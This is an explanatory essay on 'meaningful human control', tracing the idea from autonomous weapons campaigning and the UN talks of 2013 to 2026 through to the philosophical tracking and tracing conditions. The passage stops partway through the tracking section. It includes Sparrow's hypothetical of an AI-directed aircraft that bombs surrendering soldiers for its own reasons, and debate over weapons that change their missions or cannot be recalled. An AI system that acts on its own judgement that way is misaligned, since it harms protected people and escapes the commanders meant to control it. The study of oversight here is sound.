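# Meaningful human control as a test of whether humans remain in charge of AI

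## Where does the phrase "meaningful human control" come from, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people are in charge of a machine. They must be able to direct what it does and answer for the results. A formal human presence, such as somebody at a console or a signature on an order, is not enough. The phrase comes from a debate about weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group that works on laws to limit the harm weapons do, introduced it in April 2013, and by May 2014 it was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Philosophers and engineers have since applied it to cars, medicine and AI in general. It still has no agreed definition. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a survey of the subject, finds broad support for the ideal but much disagreement about how to put it into practice.

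### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how such weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it fires when the readings fit a "target profile", which is a general description of a target such as a type of military vehicle. The person therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

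None of this requires AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A more instructive example is the close-in weapon system, such as the Phalanx, a gun on a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. Missiles can arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst, so the crew sets the rules under which the gun fires, decides when to activate it, and watches it, ready to turn it off. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with such supervised defences on ships, vehicles or bases, and noted that these had been in service for decades without much dispute about their legality. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons also includes them, since it covers weapons that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance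 for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

Writers often sort weapons by where a person stands in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when a drone pilot releases every missile. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene, as the crew does with the ship's gun. With a human out of the loop, the weapon operates with nobody in a position to stop it; a land mine is a crude example. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. These labels don't cover what the person knows or has time to think about.

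That matters because the law assumes somebody is thinking. Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, come up throughout the debate:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the combatants and military objects.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
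- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians.

The ICRC reads all three as assuming that a person judges each particular situation. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must therefore assess in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and time in which it is active. This is manageable for a gun pointed at the sky over open sea but may be impossible in a city.

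### Article 36 and the button

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, would be only a small technical step, and would be legal so long as the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. The minister's promise is compatible with this if "control" only means setting the parameters of a mission, since a person always does that. Article 36 argued that setting parameters is not enough and that Britain should commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks.

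Article 36 set three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for selecting any specific object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. On this view, one attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves through a series of attacks that each require a fresh assessment of target and context. Article 36 also disputed the idea that proportionality was a software problem. The rule depends on a person making a moral judgement, and being free to make it badly, because no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive.

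*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were already dropping "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which made it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

The word "meaningful" is easier to define by what it excludes. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is fully in the loop, since no shot occurs without a human act, but has no idea what the weapon is hitting and no grounds for holding back. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of parliament that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

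A person can rely on a machine's cue and still be in control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range acts only on sensor data, perhaps within seconds, yet Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as fully in control because the pilot combines the reading with knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the philosophers who later proposed the tracking and tracing conditions, add two other ways a person can be present without having meaningful control. The person may influence one part of a process while the morally important part lies elsewhere, or may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances.

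### What the control has to consist of

Two attempts to define the phrase have been influential. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identified three components based on how people use weapons now. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

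A year later, Roff and Moyes, a managing partner of Article 36, briefed delegates to the UN talks in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They listed four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard.

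Both lists centre on an informed human decision, but they differ on what happens after launch. Roff and Moyes want some capacity to intervene, while Horowitz and Scharre reject any general requirement to be able to call off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre were responding to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, which had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They replied that nobody has ever been able to recall a thrown rock, and that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult. If most weapons in history fail the test, it cannot identify what is new about autonomy. This reply works well against the committee's proposal but less well against Roff and Moyes, who allow "timely" intervention to mean anything from picoseconds to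 days and to come from another system or process as well as a person. That flexibility creates a different problem, because one machine halting another is a useful safety feature but not obviously *human* control.

The two pairs also differ on the level at which humans should exercise control. Roff and Moyes require control over each attack, at the tactical level, and do not accept a general's order for a whole campaign as a substitute. They base this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. They fear that autonomy will broaden what counts as an "attack". If a single attack can mean a week of strikes across a province, a commander can formally comply with the law while knowing almost nothing about any one strike. Horowitz and Scharre leave the level open. A commander exercises a sort of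 control by setting rules of engagement or by ordering a particular strike, and control can also be built into a weapon's design. Under Roff and Moyes's test, the crew of the ship's gun fails if every burst is an attack, but may pass if the whole defence against a salvo counts as one. Roff and Moyes concede that the law does not mark the boundaries of an attack in practical terms.

Roff and Moyes also differ from Horowitz and Scharre on accountability. Roff and Moyes make it an element of control and extend it beyond the user to the organisations that produce the weapon. For Horowitz and Scharre, it follows from the other components, because people who make conscious and sufficiently informed decisions are accountable for them. Much of the disagreement comes from method. Horowitz and Scharre hold that no workable definition can rule out weapons that armies already use without controversy,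 while Roff and Moyes leave open how far existing practice should set the norm.

### The responsibility gap

The worry about accountability is older than the phrase "meaningful human control". Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. This principle is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The manual specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

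A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this data to steer. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no such command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing. A better programmer could not have removed the error, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine to assume responsibility for its actions. Accidents already happen for which nobody is to blame, and society usually shares the cost. But Matthias expected such cases to multiply, thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, and concluded that society would need a moral and legal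 way of dealing with the gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try if an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are clearly trying to surrender. In this example, no sensor failed and no order was garbled. The AI had reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

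It would be fair to blame the programmer for negligence. But if the makers told the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyers took on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the makers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

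Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. This works for artillery, because whoever orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. An autonomous weapon, however, selects the target itself, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. The more the choice depends on the machine, the less fair it is to punish the officer.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold it responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires something that can suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its destruction should trouble us as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war in soldiers' place would defeat the purpose. Sparrow added that no existing or planned weapon came close to being such a machine.

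The last premise is that a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths in it, because killing with nobody answerable treats the enemy like vermin. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to bear the blame.

This argument does not cover the ship's gun, since Sparrow accepts that existing weapons resemble artillery. The step about the commander also looks weaker than the rest, because an officer who releases a weapon knowing that it may choose badly has made a choice too, and can fairly be blamed for it. Roff and Moyes similarly propose treating the weapon as a tool, so that existing law on commanders applies to its user. Yet recklessness is a lesser charge than the deliberate killing of prisoners, and they note an argument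 that it is the most a commander could face, with no international framework for prosecuting it. Holding commanders responsible therefore narrows the gap in responsibility but does not clearly close it.

Sparrow considered the remedy that campaigners would later demand, which was to have a person approve every lethal decision. He argued that this would avoid the problem for a while, but that the pace of combat and the vulnerability of radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. Approval may also be a formality. Sparrow describes a pilot whose display shows icons that an AI has already sorted into friend and foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the sorting was wrong. With less time and less independent knowledge, that pilot would be in the same position as the person watching the light bulb.

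### Three purposes under one phrase

People have proposed meaningful human control for three purposes: to keep attacks lawful, to ensure that somebody is responsible, and to respect the dignity of the people the weapon targets. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini assign the human a different role for each purpose, as "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor" and "moral agency enactor" respectively.

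The argument that lawful conduct requires human control depends on what machines can do. If they cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians, a person has to. The ICRC paper does not cover accountability or ethics, but it still calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, largely because a person's legal status can change quickly, as when a soldier surrenders. This type of argument weakens if machines learn to make such distinctions better than frightened soldiers do.

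The argument from dignity does not weaken in that way, because it holds that a machine should not determine a human being's death, however accurate it is. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC described the autonomous targeting of humans as a "moral red line". In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) came to base the moral objection on dignity, arguing that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, disputes that autonomous weapons differ in this respect from weapons armies already accept. The challenge is fair, because an artillery shell does not consider its victim either. Defenders of the dignity argument have to explain why it matters that a person chose the target, when the person who fired the shell may never have seen who was there.

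Achieving one of these purposes does not guarantee the others. A soldier who knowingly shoots a prisoner has complete control and bears complete responsibility, but the act is still a crime. A weapon might comply with the law whenever it works properly, then malfunction and strike the wrong target through no one's fault. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed their pilots, as a real example of this worry. If a weapon never misidentified a combatant, and an officer had agreed in advance to answer for every death it caused, the law would be satisfied and a court would have someone to try, but the objection from dignity would remain. Nor can a government make someone responsible merely by decree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked the relevant knowledge and opportunity would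 be unfair, and hard to enforce in court.

So how much control is enough depends on the purpose. In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre found two schools of thought. One treats meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps people comply with the existing laws of war. The other treats it as a separate requirement, so a weapon that failed it would be illegal even if its use broke no other rule. Diplomats from either school can endorse the phrase, which helps explain both its popularity and the slow progress of the UN negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that governments had again made no firm commitment there.

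## What have governments agreed that human control over weapons requires?

Governments have agreed, though not yet in a treaty, that the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires control and human judgement, and they have listed measures through which people can exercise both. They have not agreed that all of these measures are compulsory, or that anybody must be able to influence a weapon after activating it.

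The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-member treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. A formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), later took over. The members decide by consensus, so any country can block a text, and the agreed wording is usually what the most reluctant military powers will accept. Diplomats have spent years negotiating a few nouns because they determine whether a person must control the weapon, its effects, or only the decision to use force.

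### Judgement in place of control

The United States has long preferred its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon, so there is no fixed minimum.

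The same paper separated judgement from control. It described an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but exercises almost no judgement, pressing a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. On the American view, a person can also exercise judgement without controlling a weapon by hand, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The United States concluded that control was the wrong thing to measure, although Article 36 had used a very similar example to argue for stricter control.

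A sound judgement at launch can be out of date by the time the weapon fires. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is fielded, unless an exemption applies.

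In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which avoided choosing between the two nouns. The principles keep humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. They also call for "human-machine interaction" that ensures compliance with the law. This interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on the operational context and on the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The term is broad enough to cover both a programmer who writes targeting software and a guard who switches the weapon on without knowing what it does. More importantly, later texts kept two ideas from the principles, that people can exercise control long before an attack and that the amount of control they need depends on the circumstances.

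### The rolling text of December 2025

In 2023 the members gave the Group the more definite task of formulating the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that changed after each round of talks. Its central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegations were still debating what this phrase meant in September 2025. The phrase was already a concession for Belgium and several other states, which had first asked for meaningful human control.

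The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, defines autonomous weapons much as the Red Cross does. It specifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. A government therefore could not escape the rules by pointing out that a person had programmed the mission, which was the loophole Article 36 saw in the British promise of 2013.

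Human judgement and control must then ensure that the weapon's "use and effects" comply with international law. The draft lists measures for achieving this. Suppose, for example, that a commander sends an armed drone to search a road for enemy tanks and destroy them.

The drone must operate under a responsible chain of command and control. A human has to assess the legal obligations, paying particular attention to the effects of the drone's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Ethical considerations also deserve "due regard", but the draft does not specify them.

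Those responsible must also be able to anticipate and control the drone's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. For example, the commander might allow the drone to attack only tanks, along ten kilometres of road, for one hour, firing at most three shots. These limits replace much of the supervision a person would otherwise provide. The commander doesn't know which tanks the drone will find, but does know roughly the most damage it can do if it works properly.

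The drone must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. For example, it may not add lorries to its list of targets or extend the search to the next village on its own. This rule addresses the learning machine that Matthias described, but only for learning in the field. The testing and legal reviews that the draft also recommends would deal with anything the drone wrongly learned before delivery.

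States should also ensure that somebody can deactivate the drone in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of that "and/or", a drone with no radio link would meet this requirement if it shut itself down after an hour, even though nobody could recall it in the meantime. States should keep the drone within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

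States "should" ensure the measures, but the draft *prohibits* using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The strictest rule on control therefore concerns the weapon's effects, and a state could skip several of the measures without breaking any prohibition, as long as it could still anticipate and limit those effects.

### The dispute over paragraph 36

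By July 2026 the requirement had become paragraph 36 of a draft final report, and Human Rights Watch (2026) named it among the key elements to keep. On 1 September delegations were discussing a revision by the chair that changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the debate. The order matters because "human" applies to both nouns in the older phrase but may apply only to judgement in the newer one.

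The United Kingdom supported the change for this reason, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces may need to obey the law. In its view, people must use their judgement to apply the law, and the forces then carry out that judgement through measures that govern people, equipment and the environment in which they use a weapon. Israel was concerned that readers might take "human judgement and control" to mean ongoing control over a weapon in operation. It maintained that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

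Pakistan replied that people take control measures just as they make judgements. People limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. If the text attached "human" only to judgement, readers could conclude that a machine might control itself. Finland pointed out that a weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack after it was too late for a person to do so, which suggests that this worry was realistic. That would be a valuable safety feature, but also a form of control that no human exercises at the time.

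Panama reminded the meeting that human control was the reason for the Group's existence. It rejected claims that the idea was new or vague, pointing to more than ten years of discussion. It also argued that without human control, nobody could establish who was legally responsible for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon. Panama still said it could accept the revised paragraph with Ireland's amendment.

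Ireland's amendment sought to ensure that people remained able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. The chair's revision allowed them to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with the law. Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation was always enough. That would conflict with the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a fresh assessment when circumstances change.

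Singapore objected that constant human control was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and leave no time for a human to intervene meaningfully. It also thought that requiring constant control would contradict the notion of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that its wording, which was close to Ireland's, did not require constant control. If the law demands a judgement at some point, somebody must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point.

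Singapore's example is a convincing argument against requiring constant supervision, but not against Norway's version. When a ship's gun fires at a missile over open sea, little that matters legally is likely to change in those few seconds, so the crew's earlier judgement still holds. But if a drone searches a road for six hours, refugees may start using the road in the third hour, and the commander would then need to make a new judgement and have a way to act on it.

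Pakistan identified what divided the two camps in its response to a United States proposal. The United States had proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before they use the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this, but warned that it might mean only that personnel act with care and diligence. The rule would then set a standard for commanders' conduct without requiring that they be able to act, so a diligent commander would satisfy it whatever the weapon could do. The drone's commander could follow every procedure and still be unable to stop it when the refugees arrive.

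Other delegations worried about the word "indirectly". Bangladesh feared that it would let human involvement become remote or procedural, and Sri Lanka called it a legal loophole. Belgium found a similar problem in the rule on mission parameters, which allowed substantial changes if "a human" authorised them. Under this wording, a weapon might propose a new mission and get approval from an employee of its manufacturer who has no part in the operation. Belgium therefore wanted the text to specify a human operating the system.

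The delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. Israel regarded them as practical tools for use "where appropriate", and Australia could not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. The Red Cross replied that the measures were already a minimum, with no fixed limits on area or time, and would become meaningless if states could choose among them. The United States took a position in between. It considered a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm always necessary, but would require redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack only where feasible. It also wanted those responsible to limit a weapon's effects as the law requires, which was stricter than the chair's text, under which they only had to be able to limit them.

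The chair's revision had also dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross wanted the limit back. Norway argued that a weapon's results are more likely to stay in line with what the commander intended if the weapon needs reauthorisation after a certain number of attacks.

The term a government preferred did not reliably show how much human control it would accept. China called human control a core element and favoured the original word order, but it wanted to delete the limits on scale, duration and area, leaving only the limit on types of target. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting later in September, records a similar position from Russia. Russia agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance, but insisted that each state should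 decide what form that control takes and that no new restrictions were necessary.

### Control over effects, and who exercises it

The Red Cross, which campaigns for strict rules, told the September meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. It presented this as part of existing law, which already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

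Requiring control over a weapon's effects avoids Horowitz and Scharre's objection that nobody can recall a thrown rock, because the thrower can see who is standing in front of it. It also allows a ship's crew to use a gun that fires too fast for them to control each shot, as long as they can keep friendly aircraft and civilians out of its way. However, this kind of control depends heavily on predicting what the weapon will do, which is hardest when the weapon chooses among targets whose legal status can change.

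The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two ways of reducing that burden. One was to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. The paper contrasts these with a civilian bus that soldiers have used for transport, which may be a lawful target while it carries them but could return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The other was to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC had already called for. The July draft contained neither provision, although earlier versions had included the restriction on objects. So the ICRC was willing to give up direct control of the weapon in return for a much narrower set of targets, but governments accepted the loss of direct control more readily than the limits on targets.

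In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued that the debate concentrates too much on an operator and a weapon at the moment of attack. Armed forces control violence through a longer process of planning and targeting. Commanders set objectives and issue guidance. Staff identify and check possible targets, choose weapons and estimate the damage. A commander then approves the strike, crews plan and carry it out, and others assess the result. A pilot may release a guided bomb at coordinates that somebody else selected, without seeing the target. If we looked only at the pilot, we might conclude that nobody was in control, although many people had made informed decisions about the target.

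Ekelhof's description supports the British claim that control involves much more than an operator's actions. It also shows why much ordinary military practice would fail a test that requires one person to understand everything. But the bomb example depends on the planners knowing the building. When a drone searches for tanks, the same staff can check a category of target, an area and a time, but nobody has examined the particular object the drone will hit. The process can therefore be just as thorough on paper while giving people less control. A long process also makes it easier for each participant to assume somebody else has checked.

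### The final report and the November conference

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the report contains a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and an account of how people exercise them and the relevant measures. The new word order therefore survived. The phrase "applicable in armed conflict" matches an American proposal that lay between the positions of Israel, which wanted to mention only humanitarian law, and other states, which wanted to mention international law in general.

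States reached consensus on the wording but could still disagree about its meaning. Just before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It understood "must" in the report to mean only obligations that each state already has. It also opposed treating the Group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

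Austria wanted the elements to become the basis for treaty negotiations. But at the preparatory meeting it complained that a few delegations had fundamentally changed the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, also reported that wording on human control and protection had been lost. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

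Those negotiations depended on the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting them. On 18 November, midway through the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Belgium and others had already given up that phrase to get consensus.

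The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The members agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding. ABC News reported that they had committed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed this as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Campaigners saw it as two more years of delay. Both descriptions are fair, because the members must now produce a text but have not promised to be bound by it.

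### Is the phrase too vague?

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed that the phrase had won wide support without any agreement on what it required. She warned that some interpretations might weaken the protections that humanitarian law already gives. For instance, a government could defend a careless strike by saying that a human had been in control. Crootof proposed treating existing humanitarian law as a floor, so that no interpretation of meaningful human control could allow less protection than the law does.

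The usual reply is that states would never have agreed on anything more precise. Ukraine came close to this view at the September meeting, when it said that leaving control and judgement partly undefined could be a deliberate strategy. It added that states adopting such a strategy should recognise that some of them could exploit the lack of a definition to act against the spirit of the law.

The talks support both the reply and Ukraine's warning. A loose phrase allowed Panama, which considers human control the central issue, to join the same consensus as Türkiye, which thinks the phrase adds nothing to existing law. But an agreement is worth more if it stops some party from doing something it would otherwise do, and it is hard to name anything that the phrase by itself would stop. Governments disagreed wherever the text became specific: on how many times a weapon may attack before somebody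 reauthorises it, which objects it may attack, and whether anybody must be able to act on a change of circumstances.

The governments agree that people must exercise as much control as they need to comply with the law, which is close to Crootof's minimum. This rules out a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee or limit, but a weapon that complies with every other rule cannot fail for lack of human control. Belgium opposed this, arguing that the text should add to humanitarian law by showing how to put human judgement and control into practice for these weapons.

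Belgium's approach seems more promising for the next two years. If the drafters made the limits on targets, area and time compulsory, they could leave "control" undefined without losing much, because the drone's commander would know what to do. A sharper definition would achieve less if the limits remained optional, since each government would still decide how far to restrict the weapon.

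## What do the tracking and tracing conditions say?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed the two conditions in 2018. They thought that policymakers and engineers had adopted the principle of meaningful human control without a theory of what it meant, and so could not work out which laws or designs it required. They began with the older question of what makes a person responsible for an ordinary action, whereas diplomats have mostly argued about what a commander must be able to do, and when.

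### Guidance control

The tracking and tracing conditions are based on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) require the mechanism that produces the action to be moderately responsive to reasons and to be the person's own. "Mechanism" means little more than a way of coming to act, as Fischer (2010) explains in *Precis of My Way*. Ordinary practical reasoning is one such mechanism, and secret electrical stimulation of the brain would be another.

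The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the first requirement with Matilda, who is waltzing and enjoying it immensely. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. Her dancing is responsive to reasons because she would stop if she had a good enough reason. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 and for no other sum, not even $1,001, her responses would have no sane pattern, and she would fail the requirement.

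Requiring a person to respond to every good reason would be too strict. People who knowingly do wrong are ignoring a good reason, so none of them would be responsible for what they did. Fischer and Ravizza settle on a moderate standard, which requires the mechanism behind an action to respond to a coherent range of reasons, including some moral ones. Suppose Matilda hears that her mother is badly hurt, admits that she ought to go, and keeps dancing. She can still be responsible, because she would have acted on plenty of other reasons. An agoraphobic who cannot bring himself to go into the street to rescue somebody also sees what he ought to do. He differs from Matilda because his phobia makes it extremely hard for him to respond.

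The second requirement, ownership, is meant to rule out manipulation. If a hypnotist secretly gave Matilda a new way of making decisions, it would not be hers, even if it responded perfectly well to reasons. People make a decision-making mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that their choices affect the world, they accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects, and they believe both things because of evidence rather than trickery. They do not have to control every step. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a person who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result, because they knowingly relied on a random device.

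Fischer and Ravizza's theory suited their purpose partly because it is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Some rival theories tie responsibility to a special human power to escape such causes. On those theories, a person who delegates a decision to a machine might seem to give up responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza base responsibility on how the process leading to the action works. They do not require regulative control, which includes the power to bring about a different outcome.

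### From one mind to a whole system

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory by drawing on philosophers who regard the mind as extending into tools and surroundings. If a weapon is part of the process through which a commander acts, we can ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and belongs to somebody, just as we can with Matilda's deliberation. This step seems sound even if one doubts that a tool can be part of a mind. People are already held responsible for what they do with coins and traps, so it is enough that the machine is part of how they act.

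The "system" therefore includes more than the machine. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that for a self-driving car, it covers the people who operate the car, the traffic around it, and the legal and political arrangements that govern the roads. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of humans and robot swarms, likewise treats meaningful human control as a property of people and technology together, from design and training to deployment and review.

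This gives designers more than one way to satisfy the conditions. A car that cannot drive safely among pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that pedestrians cannot enter. The machine also needs no moral understanding of its own, because the people can supply it, provided that their understanding affects what the machine does.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. This applies no matter how many layers of software and equipment separate a person from the final effects. "Demonstrably and verifiably" means that somebody must also be able to show that the system responds this way.

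The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires a belief to vary with the fact. To know something, a person must be such that they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a tennis fan watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee, returns to see Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumed and Federer did win. The fan's belief is true and well grounded, but it is not knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

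Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a method that a soldier uses to find out whether children are present at a target:

- If children were present, the method would indicate that they were.
- If children were not present, the method would not indicate that they were.

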